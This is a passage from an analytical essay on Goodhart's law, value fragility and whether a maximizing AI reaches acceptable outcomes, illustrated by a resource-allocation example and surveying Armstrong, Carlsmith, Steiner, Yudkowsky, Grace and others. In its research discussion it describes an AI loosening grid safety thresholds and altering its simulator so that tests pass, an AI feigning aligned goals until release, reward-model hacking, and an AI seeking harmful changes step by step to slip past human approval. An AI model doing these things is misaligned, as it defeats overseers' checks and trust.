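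The same thing happens with any linear objective over a bounded region with flat sides. Along any straight line through a point inside the region, a linear score either rises in one direction or stays the same in both, so an agent can move to a side without lowering its score. It can then move along the side in the same way until it reaches a corner, so some corner is always among the best options. If the three weights are exactly equal, every division scores 33.3 and the AI loses nothing by choosing at random, but if the weights differ even slightly, the best options are a single corner or the points along one edge.

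Designers could try to correct the AI by setting minimums. If they require 5 units of good 2, it chooses 95, 5 and 0. If they then require 5 units of good 3 as well, it chooses 90, 5 and 5. Yudkowsky expects that when people forbid one extreme solution, the new maximum tends to be at another extreme. In this small example, two corrections are enough to bring the AI into the region that is acceptable on some reading. But it chooses a corner of that region, which is acceptable only if the minimum is exactly 5. A random pick from the same region would have had a 41.9% chance of being acceptable on every reading. If the designers had required 15 units of each good, the AI would have chosen 70, 15 and 15, which is acceptable on every reading.

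#### Diminishing returns

For most goods, an extra unit matters less to people the more they already have. A proxy can reflect this with logarithms:

w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂ + w₃ ln x₃,

where the weights add up to 1. One more unit of good i now adds about wᵢ/xᵢ to the score. The AI moves units towards whichever good has the highest ratio and stops when the ratios are equal, which happens when xᵢ = 100wᵢ. Each good gets a share of the budget equal to its weight. With weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the AI chooses 34, 33 and 33, which is acceptable on every reading. It maximizes just as strictly as the linear AI and has the same weights, but it ends up near the middle of the triangle.

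Between these two cases, how close the maximizer's choice is to a corner depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose x units of a good are worth the good's weight times xᵖ, where p is between 0 and 1. The maximizer then gives each good a share proportional to its weight raised to the power 1/(1 − p). The table uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Worth of x units, before weighting | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Acceptable |
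|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln x | 50 | 30 | 20 | On every reading |
| x⁰·⁵ | 65.8 | 23.7 | 10.5 | If the minimum is at most 10.5 |
| x⁰·⁷⁵ | 86.6 | 11.2 | 2.2 | On no reading |
| x⁰·⁹ | 99.4 | 0.6 | 0.01 | On no reading |
| x | 100 | 0 | 0 | On no reading |

Returns diminish in every row except the last, so diminishing returns alone do not make the AI's choice acceptable. Returns must also diminish fast enough, given the weights and the budget.

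The logarithmic case also helps the optimist, because it shows that the size of the acceptable region can be good evidence about what a maximizer will choose. If the weights are uniformly random, so is the division the AI chooses, because each good's share equals its weight. The result is acceptable on some reading with probability 72.25% and on every reading with probability 30.25%, just as if the AI had chosen a division at random. For a linear AI with random weights, both probabilities are zero.

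#### Leaving out a good

Now suppose the proxy is logarithmic but includes only goods 1 and 2, with equal weights. The AI chooses 50, 50 and 0, because a unit of good 3 adds nothing to its score, while an extra unit of either other good always adds something. This division is unacceptable on every reading, even though both goods in the proxy have diminishing returns. The division is also unacceptable if the proxy includes all three goods but gives one a weight below 0.05, because that good then gets less than 5 units, which is too little on every reading.

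More resources help in some of these cases. With a budget of 1,000 units, the AI in the x⁰·⁷⁵ row allocates about 22 units to good 3, which is enough on every reading. But an AI whose proxy leaves out good 3 allocates nothing to it, however large its budget is.

In this example, therefore, the maximizer goes to an extreme only if returns are nearly constant or the proxy omits, or almost omits, something of value. Both conditions seem easy to create by accident. Anyone who tells an AI to produce as many smiles or widgets as possible has specified constant returns, since the thousandth counts as much as the first. An objective meant to cover everything people care about is more likely to go wrong by leaving something out.

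### When an omission is costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies omissions in a more general model. People's utility U depends on L attributes of the world and rises with each of them. A constraint C limits which combinations are possible, so raising one attribute leaves less room for the others. Each attribute has a minimum value. The AI gets a proxy for U that covers only some of the attributes.

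Their first theorem is that if optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise, the AI could raise its score by taking a little more from an omitted attribute and adding to one in the proxy. The choice of 50, 50 and 0 is an example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state may not be bad for people. If people cared only about the total x₁ + x₂ + x₃, then 50, 50 and 0 would be as good as an even split, but if their utility were the sum of the logarithms, it would fall without limit as good 3 approached zero.

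The second theorem gives conditions that guarantee a loss. For every utility level u, the set of states that are possible (ignoring the minimums) and have utility of at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly speaking, if the world changes far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than u. Utility that is just a total fails this test, because people would accept an endless series of one-for-one trades between goods. If the test is met, then for any u, any incomplete proxy and any attribute it omits, optimization eventually pushes utility down to u or below if the attribute's minimum is low enough. Conversely, if the test fails, an AI can fully optimize some incomplete proxy without such a guaranteed loss.

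Diminishing returns in a proxy protect the goods it includes, but diminishing returns in people's own values make omitting a good from the proxy more harmful, because a little more of a plentiful good cannot make up for the loss of another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the test is met if the benefit of increasing each attribute, relative to the resources required, never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, and some technical conditions hold. This is awkward for the optimist, because values that require enough of each good can leave a large acceptable region but also make it dangerous to forget one of the goods.

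The loss can be modest if the omitted attributes cannot fall very far. In the paper's example, a recommendation system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the designers reward only the sum of revenue and engagement quality, and the other two fall to zero, the rewarded attributes reach about 7.1 each and utility is 14.1, or 71% of the maximum. That is a serious loss for a platform but hardly a catastrophe. The unlimited losses in the theorem require attributes that can fall much further.

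The model also assumes that every attribute competes for the same limited capacity. In practice, promoting some of the values left out of the proxy helps achieve the ones in it. A factory owner who cares only about output still has a reason to keep workers healthy. But this protection lasts only as long as output depends on the workers, and a very capable AI might not need them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people do benefit if the AI can hold every omitted attribute constant. The AI with the incomplete logarithmic proxy would then leave good 3 at 33.3 units if it started from an even split. They also show that regular updates to the proxy can help. But they acknowledge that it is hard to make an AI avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

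### Is a high score a bad sign?

In the smile and allocation examples, the reader can see what the proxy misses, but people judging real futures might not be able to. Armstrong (2014), in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, imagines a search through possible future worlds for the one that does best under inspection. The inspectors use their values, their curiosity and every test they can think of, but a whole world is far more complicated than any inspection. A siren world looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering. A marketing world is the one best suited to winning over the inspectors, whether or not it hides anything terrible.

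Armstrong expects marketing worlds to be bad because anything used to make a world seem good can't also be used to make it good. He compares people who are really happy with puppets whose operator can make them appear to feel anything. The operator can get the higher score on any test of how happy people look, because happy people have other things to do than display their happiness to an observer.

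Armstrong's remedy resembles the optimistic reply, but the optimist assumes an AI will choose more or less at random, whereas Armstrong thinks people have to arrange for that. He suggests that they set a standard such as "yeah, that's really great" and pick at random from the worlds that meet it. Siren and marketing worlds win when the highest score decides, but he thinks ordinary acceptable worlds greatly outnumber them. Another option is to consider only the worlds that could result from 25 important yes-or-no decisions, which number about 33 million. He thinks that is too few to be likely to include a marketing world, as long as none of the decisions involves switching on an AI that itself optimizes for passing inspection.

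Several commenters were unconvinced. One distinguished how good a world really is from how well it scores. The highest-scoring world is probably not the best one, but it could still be well above average. If the score is people's best estimate of how good a world is, the highest-scoring world even seems to be their best choice. If score and goodness are unrelated among the worlds that meet the standard, the highest-scoring world is on average exactly as good as a random one. Armstrong agreed that a difference between the highest-scoring world and the best one was not enough. He replied that a world with the highest possible score probably diverts effort from what is really good, just as a world that grew as many bananas as possible would probably have no room for apples.

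The allocation example shows when each side is right. Suppose the score is the amount of good 1, and the AI picks at random from all divisions that give good 1 at least t units.

| Least amount of good 1 (t) | Chance that the pick is acceptable on every reading |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.25% |
| 15 | 41.9% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 60 | 6.25% |
| 70 or more | 0% |

Raising the standard to 15 units helps, because every division that is acceptable on every reading gives good 1 at least that much. Raising it further makes the outcome worse, because each additional unit is taken from the other goods. Armstrong is right about a score like this one, and choosing at random from the divisions that meet a moderate standard is much better than maximizing.

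But if the score is the logarithmic proxy with all three goods and equal weights, the commenters are right. The top-scoring division is an even split, which is acceptable on every reading, while a random division has only a 30.25% chance of being acceptable on every reading, so choosing at random would discard useful information. The commenters are also right about scores that depend on something irrelevant that takes no resources, such as the colour of the containers, because maximizing such a score does neither harm nor good.

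A high score is therefore a bad sign only where raising it further uses up something that people value and the score doesn't fully count. The puppets are plausibly such a case, but only when the search is powerful. Armstrong considers the idea that being happy is easier than pretending to be, since a siren world needs a vast apparatus to conceal what it is like. For an agent with few options, making people happy may well be the easiest way to make them look happy. The conflict arises once the agent can control appearances directly, so good results from weaker agents are limited evidence about stronger ones.

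### Random outcomes and random behaviour

A maximizer can also be dangerous when a high score is not a sign that an outcome is bad. The main theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) assumes that how good one outcome is carries no information about how good any other is. An AI that maximizes an objective unrelated to human values then brings about an outcome that is random with respect to those values. This is the commenters' case of unrelated scores. But Marklund and colleagues have in mind a world in which the vast majority of outcomes are nearly worthless, so a random outcome is very likely to be a catastrophe.

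Random behaviour is much safer than a random outcome. If an untrained neural network controls a humanoid robot, the robot falls over and the world stays much as it was. The paper makes the same point with an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the AI acts at random, it will struggle to get a change accepted. If it is very capable and its objective rewards few outages and passing simulation tests, it may loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass, which puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. Someone who is reassured by the idea of an AI choosing at random may be picturing random behaviour, which can be safe even if few outcomes are acceptable, because it mostly leaves things as they are.

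Marklund and colleagues go on to ask how much designers would have to tell a maximizer about their values to avoid catastrophe. In the simplest version of their model, a fraction p of outcomes is safe, and each outcome is attainable with probability a. For the AI to reach a safe outcome with probability v, which is greater than p, the designers must convey at least

(1/a) × [v log₂(v/p) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − p))] bits.

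The part in square brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/a accounts for the AI needing alternatives, since it may find that it can't reach the first safe outcomes it knows of.

In the formula, the minimum number of bits required falls as the share of safe outcomes rises. Let v be 90% and a be one in a million. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, the minimum is about 8.5 million bits, or roughly a megabyte. If 72.25% are safe, as in the allocation example on the lenient standard, it is about 138,000 bits, or 17 kilobytes. The real requirement could be much greater, but neither minimum is large compared with the data that developers already use to train AI systems.

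Marklund and colleagues are pessimistic because they use much larger numbers. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that an AI might need millions or billions of outcomes to fall back on. But writing out an outcome in full is different from finding a safe one. By their own calculation, the information needed to find a safe outcome depends on what fraction of outcomes is safe, and it would reach terabytes only if that fraction were astronomically small. An optimist denies that it is, but has to say which outcomes to include when calculating the fraction, because nearly all physically possible arrangements of matter contain no people.

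Another weakness is the assumption that outcomes are independent. In the allocation example, someone who learns that 40, 30 and 30 is acceptable can be fairly confident that 41, 30 and 29 is too. Marklund and colleagues partly allow for this by grouping similar outcomes, so that an AI can generalize perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. They argue that the burden on designers could still be prohibitive. They leave other kinds of generalization to future work, including the kind that matters most here, which is inferring something about unfamiliar outcomes from what people say about familiar ones.

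## Is an outcome at the edge of the acceptable region a bad one?

An outcome at the edge of the acceptable region is still acceptable. On reading r, its score u_r(x) equals the threshold t_r, so it is exactly good enough, and anyone who dislikes the outcomes there has set the threshold too low. A maximizer often ends up at the edge of what its objective allows, but the counter-reply needs a further premise to show that people should mind.

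An outcome at the edge of the acceptable region, where a small change would make it unacceptable, need not be extreme in the sense of being far from anything people are used to. In the allocation example, the division 70, 15 and 15 is at the edge of the region that is acceptable on every reading, but it is fairly ordinary. The division 100, 0 and 0 is extreme, and it is unacceptable on every reading.

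Five premises could fill the gap:

- The AI has the boundary in the wrong place.
- The edge is acceptable on only a few readings.
- The boundary is itself vague.
- Small steps that each seem acceptable lead out of the region.
- Readings that agree about ordinary outcomes disagree about extreme ones.

### A boundary in the wrong place

Suppose an acceptable outcome needs at least 15 units of every good, but the designers mistakenly give the AI a floor of 14 and tell it to maximize good 1. It will always choose 72, 14 and 14, which is unacceptable because goods 2 and 3 are each one unit short. An AI that picked at random from the divisions meeting the same floor would choose an acceptable one 89.9% of the time.

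Having more goods makes this worse, because the maximizer pushes every other good down to its floor. If there are 20 floors and each has an independent 10% chance of being too low, the chance that all are high enough is only 12%.

However, 14 units is only slightly less than 15, and a small shortfall may do little harm. A misplaced boundary is dangerous if the mistake is large or if value drops steeply at the boundary, as it does when a lorry is slightly too heavy for a bridge.

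Small mistakes can also cause large shortfalls. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) studied 90 problems from a standard collection in linear programming, which maximizes a linear objective within linear limits. They slightly changed the uncertain numbers in each problem and checked whether the original optimal solution still satisfied the limits. In 13 of the problems, changes of 0.01% could make the solution violate some limit by more than 50%. One limit required a sum of large positive and negative terms, some in the tens of thousands, to be at least 23.4. The optimal solution met this requirement exactly, so errors of 0.1% in the uncertain numbers could leave the sum about 105 short.

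The same study also partly supports the optimist. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski looked for solutions that would respect the limits despite such errors, and were surprised to find them almost as good as the original optimum. In the allocation example, raising the floor from 14 to 16 reduces good 1 only from 72 units to 68. Designers can therefore add a margin of safety while losing little, provided they know roughly how wrong they might be. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, doubt that designers can know this for general-purpose AI. They argue that training always leaves some deviation from the intended objective, and that nobody can tell in advance how much optimization will make that deviation harmful.

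This premise gives the counter-reply real force, but it has nothing to do with indeterminacy. Designers can misplace a perfectly exact boundary.

### An edge that few readings accept

The minimum is now indeterminate again, anywhere from 5 to 15 units. The table shows what an AI that maximizes good 1 chooses under three floors, and compares that AI with one that picks at random from the divisions meeting the same floor.

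| Floor for each good | Maximizer's choice | Readings that accept the maximizer's choice | Average share of readings that accept a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90, 5, 5 | Only the most lenient | 68.9% |
| 10 | 80, 10, 10 | Half | 90.1% |
| 15 | 70, 15, 15 | All | 100% |

The maximizer does worse than the random AI under the two lower floors, because it gives goods 2 and 3 no more than it has to. Both always succeed under the highest floor. An outcome at the edge is harmless if the AI aims for outcomes that are acceptable under every reading, but good 1 then gets 70 units instead of 90.

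Even under a floor of 10, the counter-reply doesn't show that 80, 10 and 10 is bad, though people usually draw that conclusion from it. If there is no fact about whether 10 units is enough, there is no fact about whether 80, 10 and 10 is acceptable. A critic can say only that it isn't clearly acceptable, which may be reason enough to avoid it when the decision is irreversible.

Raising the floor does not help when no outcome satisfies every reading. For example, 100 units are not enough to satisfy all of the three readings that each require 40 units for a different good. If the AI has to satisfy only one of them, it can give all 100 units to good 1, although a split of 50, 50 and 0 would satisfy two.

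### A boundary that is itself vague

The floor of 15 works only because the example stipulates which readings are admissible. Williamson objected to supervaluationism on the grounds that nobody can say exactly which readings of a real vague word are admissible. The term "borderline case" has borderline cases too, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of twilight, which lies between day and night but has no clear beginning. Someone who puts a buffer zone between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" therefore has to say where the buffer begins, and adding more zones only postpones the question.

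Some philosophers think higher-order vagueness is an illusion, partly because ordinary speakers never mention borderline borderline cases. Its defenders reply that people also avoid saying "a million million", which is confusing but meaningful. Bobzien (2013), in *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings*, argues that those who call higher-order vagueness incoherent or illusory have confused it with a different kind of borderline borderline case. Diana Raffman thinks speakers are never obliged to call a case borderline, and finds some support in the minority of fluent speakers who draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. An optimist might welcome this, since it suggests that a person who says 10 units is plainly "enough" is not misusing the word.

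An AI can often avoid this dispute by using a condition that guarantees acceptability, even if the condition doesn't match the boundary exactly. Nobody knows exactly when day begins, but noon is clearly part of it. Similarly, if the doubtful minimums are around 15, then 20 units is clearly enough, and a floor of 20 gives 60, 20 and 20. Mark Sainsbury suggests that belonging to a vague category is less like fitting into a pigeonhole than like being drawn to a magnetic pole. If so, an AI should stay close to the clear cases instead of looking for the boundary.

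This only works if there is room to spare. With six goods, a minimum of 15 each uses 90 of the 100 units. If a minimum of 17 each is arguably admissible, meeting it would take 102 units, so no division is beyond dispute.

### Small steps that add up

In one version of the sorites paradox, a hundred-year-old is still a child because one more day never ends childhood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the paradox requires a series of cases in which neighbours hardly differ, and a word that clearly applies at one end and clearly does not at the other. Dorothy Edgington finds the same pattern in everyday choices, where one more chocolate never matters to a dieter and an unwelcome task can always wait until tomorrow.

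The series of small cuts that takes a good from 15 units to nothing has the same form. A simple maximizer doesn't need such steps, because it can go straight to the highest-scoring option. But if people have to approve each change, an AI that benefits from the cuts has a reason to ask for them one at a time. Two theories of vagueness suggest how people might respond. Delia Graff Fara held that the boundary of a vague word shifts with the speaker's interests, so that it never falls between the cases the speaker is comparing. On her view, a supervisor who considers each cut separately could approve every one. Raffman thinks speakers do eventually change their verdict, but then also change their minds about some of the earlier cases. A supervisor who stopped the cuts at 8 units might then decide that 9 and 10 had already been too few, which would be too late if the cuts were irreversible.

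These are theories about the use of words, and supervising an AI may be different. In any case, a simple precaution is to compare each proposal with the starting point instead of the previous step. Dieters do something similar when they set an arbitrary but effective limit of three chocolates a week. The paradox gives no reason to think that the edge of the region is bad, although it shows that step-by-step approval is a poor way to stay inside.

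### Ordinary cases and extreme ones

The premise most closely tied to indeterminacy comes from Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018). People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. Different measures of happiness likewise put different countries on top. Scandinavian countries come first when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is. The word "happiness" still has meaning, since everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain.

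Alexander suggests that children learn the word "happy" from clear cases, which do not settle whether it means being satisfied with one's life or often feeling good. Two people could learn different meanings and still give the same answer to 99.9% of questions. They might not notice the difference until someone asked them whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier.

Alexander thinks people learn morality in the same way. Every moral system fits ordinary judgments, such as that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good. Taken to extremes, utilitarianism leads to filling the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality leads to singing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He then doubts his metaphor, because the person with the strongest arms still has a good grip, but a universe of drugged rats is an abomination by religious standards. He prefers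 to compare moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area, which share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then separate to end on opposite sides of the map.

The two metaphors have very different consequences for AI. If two normally distributed measures have a correlation of 0.9, people who score 4 standard deviations above the mean on one will score, on average, 3.6 above it on the other. If readings of human values were correlated in this way, an AI that maximized one of them would do extremely well on the rest.

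The train lines are an analogy for readings of human values that agree only because of the options people have had so far. Suppose three readings each count a single, different good, and people have only ever seen budgets split evenly among the three goods. The readings then agree about every comparison people have seen, because a larger budget is better under all of them. Once an AI can divide 100 units as it likes, the best division under each reading gives all 100 to one good and is worth nothing under the other two. Past agreement is therefore reassuring only if it did not depend on the goods rising and falling together.

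This causes most trouble for an optimist who is content with outcomes that are acceptable on some reading. An outcome at the end of one train line is superb on one reading and dreadful on others, yet this optimist would count it as a success. Alexander finds both ends repugnant, because his morality requires following all the lines at once. He adds that this is a problem only for people who, like him, think morality depends on human ideas of it, since someone who believes in independent moral facts can simply do what is right.

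Readers of the essay concluded that people should stay where most moral systems agree. One of them replied that this is excellent advice for everyone alive, since no one has the power to remake the world, but less helpful for thinking about a being that does. Readings also sometimes agree about extremes. All the readings in the original allocation example reject 100, 0 and 0, so an AI that chose that allocation would have failed.

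### Would another person's values fail the same test?

Joe Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* uses Alexander's train lines to examine value fragility, the claim that slightly different values, strongly optimized, lead to very different outcomes. The best argument he has found for it relies on extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy that tracks value in ordinary cases stops tracking it in the extreme cases that strong optimization reaches. If the proxy stops tracking value completely, the outcome that scores highest on it is no better on average than a random one, as in Marklund and colleagues' model. Carlsmith says the argument isn't conclusive and needs a much fuller account of when and why proxies stop tracking value.

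Carlsmith then observes that the argument also applies to humans. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care above all about preventing suffering. The two groups think alike and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it. Yudkowsky considers a future that repeats one perfect experience forever nearly worthless, yet some of Carlsmith's friends hold values that would permit it. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree slightly about which pleasure is best. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that people should not trust even their future selves, because something as minor as reading a book or having indigestion might change their values.

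Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would use such power far better than an AI that wanted only paperclips. This might be because people converge on similar values when they reflect, but he regards that as a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Or slightly different values may often not be disastrous, even when someone optimizes for them strongly. If that is true of differences between people, some imperfectly aligned AIs might also do reasonably well.

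The same reasoning applies to the readings of one person's values, which differ much as the values of similar people do. If most people would be tolerable rulers by one another's standards, then an outcome that is ideal on one reading may be tolerable on the rest. That would help the optimist more than any argument about the size of the acceptable region, because it concerns the outcomes that a maximizer picks.

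Carlsmith suspects that much of the danger comes from imagining any single agent with complete control. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because nobody is powerful enough to impose one set on everyone. He warns that this is limited comfort, because AI could upset the balance of power. Having many AIs would not help if none cared about people and people had nothing to offer them.

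A commenter on the essay thought even this was too gloomy. The commenter argued that if adding powerful agents with different values were always bad for a person, ordinary population growth would be bad too, but few people would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion. The commenter accepted that things could go badly if AIs were warlike or united against humans. The comparison works for agents that each have a little power and gain from cooperating. It is much less relevant to a single maximizer that can reach extreme outcomes by itself, which is the kind of agent the counter-reply is about.

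### If there are no true values to compare with

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. People who discuss it usually compare a proxy U with a person's true values V, and conclude that optimizing U makes it diverge from V. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of posts about AIs that learn human values, Charlie Steiner rejects this comparison because he thinks humans have no V. A person is a physical system, and anyone who infers values from it must decide which atoms belong to the person and what to do if the person says different things at different times. In the last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, he argues that several accounts of what someone wants can be acceptable models of the same brain.

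Steiner calls the usual picture Absolute Goodhart. He replaces it with Relative Goodhart, which compares one reasonable model of a person's values with other reasonable models. These models correspond to readings. Optimizing for one model can make it diverge from the others, and the models start to disagree when the world leaves what he calls their domain of validity. The two pictures agree in easy cases. For example, any sensible model of the values of the researchers who trained an AI to play CoastRunners implies that they wanted the boat to finish the race.

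Whether values are unknown or indeterminate affects the choice in one of Steiner's examples, where someone uses ten models of his own tastes to choose a meal. Nine models give a strange dish 2 out of 10, and the last gives it 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so the strange dish easily beats one that all ten models rate at 8. Steiner accepts that averaging would be right if one of the models were true and the person didn't know which. Since none is the true one, he prefers a rule that gives more weight to the pessimistic models. He perhaps draws the contrast too sharply, because a cautious person who was merely ignorant might also refuse to let a single model determine the choice. But the example shows how treating values as indeterminate can make a decision more conservative.

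Steiner therefore denies that there is a hidden heaven among the strange outcomes where models disagree. He thinks the whole idea of human preferences breaks down there, which he considers bad. He supports this mainly with a preference about how one's own values should be interpreted, which he expects most people to share. This would not persuade someone who was happy to gamble on the model that rates such an outcome highly. A commenter also raised the practical difficulty that the future will differ from the past anyway, especially if people want AIs to invent new technologies, so sometimes every available option is unfamiliar.

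Steiner accepts part of the optimistic reply. He says an AI that learns values only has to land "somewhere in the fuzzy blob of values" that one could attribute to people, which is much better than having to hit a vanishingly small point. But he calls finding a way to do this the biggest unsolved problem, and even with this wider target he wants the AI to be conservative about pushing the world into unfamiliar states.

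Another commenter objected that Goodhart arguments don't need true values. They are meant to show that something is impossible or very difficult, and granting that true values exist only makes such an argument stronger. If optimizing a proxy goes wrong even when true values exist, the difficulty remains without them and is probably worse, or at least different. The commenter also thought Steiner had shown only that values are hard to infer. Steiner replied that his main target was the habit of judging an AI against a unique standard, and that the big question was how to define misalignment without such a standard.

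Whether the problem gets worse depends on the standard of success. If the minimum in the allocation example is exactly 10, a floor of 10 is enough. If the minimum is indeterminate between 5 and 15, the AI needs a floor of 15 to satisfy every reading but only 5 to satisfy at least one. So the objection is correct if the AI must satisfy every reading, but wrong if satisfying one is enough. Steiner's approach has one advantage, which is that people can compare models with each other but can't compare anything with a V they don't know. But a floor of 15 would protect them equally well if there were one true minimum, unknown to them, between 5 and 15, and in both cases they would have to know the range.

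They could easily get the range wrong by relying on models that share a mistake. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) discusses this problem for reward models, which are trained to predict what people will approve of. Reward models that perform similarly on their training data can give sharply different scores once optimization leads to unfamiliar outputs, and a system could treat this disagreement as a warning that the scores are no longer reliable. However, training several models from different random starting points does not guarantee that they make different errors. If they share an error, an AI could find an outcome that every model accepts but people would reject.

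## How accurate must an AI's goals be to reach the region?

Developers influence outcomes indirectly, by shaping an AI's goals through training or a written objective. The AI then brings about whatever outcome best satisfies those goals. A goal is acceptable on a reading if an AI that maximizes it chooses an outcome in that reading's acceptable region. The optimistic reply therefore depends on acceptable goals being common, which a large region of acceptable outcomes doesn't guarantee.

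### Acceptable goals in the allocation example

A goal in the allocation example consists of three weights that add up to 1 and a rule for what x units of a good are worth before weighting. Suppose every combination of weights is equally likely. If the rule is logarithmic, acceptable goals are exactly as common as acceptable outcomes. If it is linear, the region of acceptable outcomes is the same, but no goals are acceptable, apart from exact ties between weights.

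The table adds some other rules. Its last column shows how far one good's weight can fall below the equal weights of two others before that good gets less than 15 units, the strictest minimum.

| Worth of x units, before weighting | Goals acceptable on some reading | Goals acceptable on every reading | Largest safe shortfall in one weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/x | 97.1% | 70.1% | 87.5% |
| ln x | 72.25% | 30.25% | 64.7% |
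| x⁰·⁵ | 31.2% | 9.0% | 40.6% |
| x⁰·⁷⁵ | 9.3% | 2.4% | 22.9% |
| x⁰·⁹ | 1.6% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| x | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the rule x⁰·⁹, each good's share is proportional to the tenth power of its weight, so a good whose weight is 10% lower than the others' gets only about a third as much as each of the others. Under the rule −1/x, the shares are proportional to the square roots of the weights, so they are more equal than the weights, and acceptable goals are even more common than acceptable outcomes.

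Drawing the weights uniformly at random is only a way of counting goals, since developers don't choose weights that way. Developers who aimed for equal weights and missed by up to 5% on each good would satisfy every reading under all these rules except the linear one. But none of the rules helps if one of the weights is zero.

### The claim that value is fragile

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* warns about omissions of this kind. He claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goal system shaping it has reliably inherited human values in detail. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feelings of discovery, love and friendship without caring whether it had discovered anything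 or loved or helped anyone. Yudkowsky also imagines an agent that makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, although he isn't sure this is possible.

Yudkowsky thinks more than one kind of single error would be fatal, but not that every error would be. He would welcome a strange future, such as a galactic civilization whose members pursued pleasures he can't imagine, but he thinks such a civilization will arise only if human values shape the future. He argues that most possible maximizers would explore as much as was efficient and then repeat the best thing they had found, whereas some people expect any intelligent mind to dislike repetition. He leaves most of the supporting argument to his earlier posts.

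The example of boredom is less clear if human values are indeterminate. Some of Carlsmith's friends have values that permit endless repetition. If some readings of human values also permit it, a mind without boredom could reach an outcome acceptable on those readings. A universe with no conscious beings would be acceptable on far fewer readings.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) expands on doubts about fragility she first raised in 2019. She observes that Yudkowsky's examples remove one component of human values entirely, which implies little about smaller errors. By the same standard, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. An adult writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. But an image generator trained on many photographs hardly ever leaves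 out a nose, and Grace thinks an AI that learns values from data could be similarly accurate.

Her distinction between small errors and omissions holds for some rules in the allocation example. If good 3's weight is 10% lower than the others', a logarithmic AI allocates 31 units to good 3 instead of 33, and it allocates none only if the weight is zero. A linear AI allocates nothing to good 3 in either case.

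The comparison with faces is also imperfect because an image generator produces typical faces and does not search for the image that scores highest as a face. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of a neural network, they tend to get noise and meaningless patterns. An AI could therefore understand ordinary human lives very well and still choose something dreadful when it searched for the best possible life. Grace doubts that useful AI systems will maximize so thoroughly, partly because customers would avoid systems that did great damage whenever their goals were slightly wrong.

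Grace also argues from something like indeterminacy. A person who reflected at length might arrive at different values depending on somewhat arbitrary features of the reflection, so even one person's values may cover a region instead of a point. An AI with slightly wrong values might then match some version of that person. This applies the optimistic reply directly to goals, so it doesn't need a step from outcomes to goals. However, it works only if the AI's errors resemble the ways the person's reflection could have varied. Grace accepts that the region might have no width in some directions. In the allocation example, the readings differ on how much of each good is enough, but an AI that ignores a good is unacceptable on all of them.

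She concludes that the dispute is about how far an AI's values will be from human ones and how far is too far. Some of the distance comes from finite training data, and more data would help reduce it. More worryingly, training could produce an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals until they release it. Such an AI's real goals could be almost anything.

### Fragile to which errors?

Grace's doubts in 2019 started a long exchange among AI safety researchers. Alex Turner complained that people were debating whether value is fragile without specifying what goes wrong or what happens next. He defined fragility as how much the value of the future changes when the goals of whoever steers it change in certain ways, given some account of how those goals take effect. Two people who agree about how inaccurate the goals will be may therefore still disagree about fragility. One may call value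 fragile because she expects a single maximizer to take over quickly, while the other may deny it because he expects many partly aligned systems and time for corrections. Turner also praised a comment by Steve Byrnes, who had pointed out that an AI that respected people's desire for control would ask before doing anything irreversible, so they could correct it later.

John Wentworth preferred to set aside how events unfold and ask which measure of distance makes value fragile. Two goals that seem similar to a person may be far apart in the way an AI represents the world, and nobody knows which measure is relevant. In the allocation example, the linear goals with weights (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) are very close when measured by their weights. But an AI with the first goal gives all 100 units to good 1, and an AI with the second gives them all to good 2.

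Rohin Shah replied that machine learning seems very good at learning measures of distance. For example, simple mathematical rules for recognizing images or speech would be fragile, yet trained systems recognize both well. Wentworth answered that a system can predict images accurately without grouping them as people do, and that nobody could verify that its concept of value was the human one. Much of their disagreement was about the standard of proof. Shah was predicting what would probably happen, while Wentworth wanted the kind of assurance engineers want before building the world's largest bridge.

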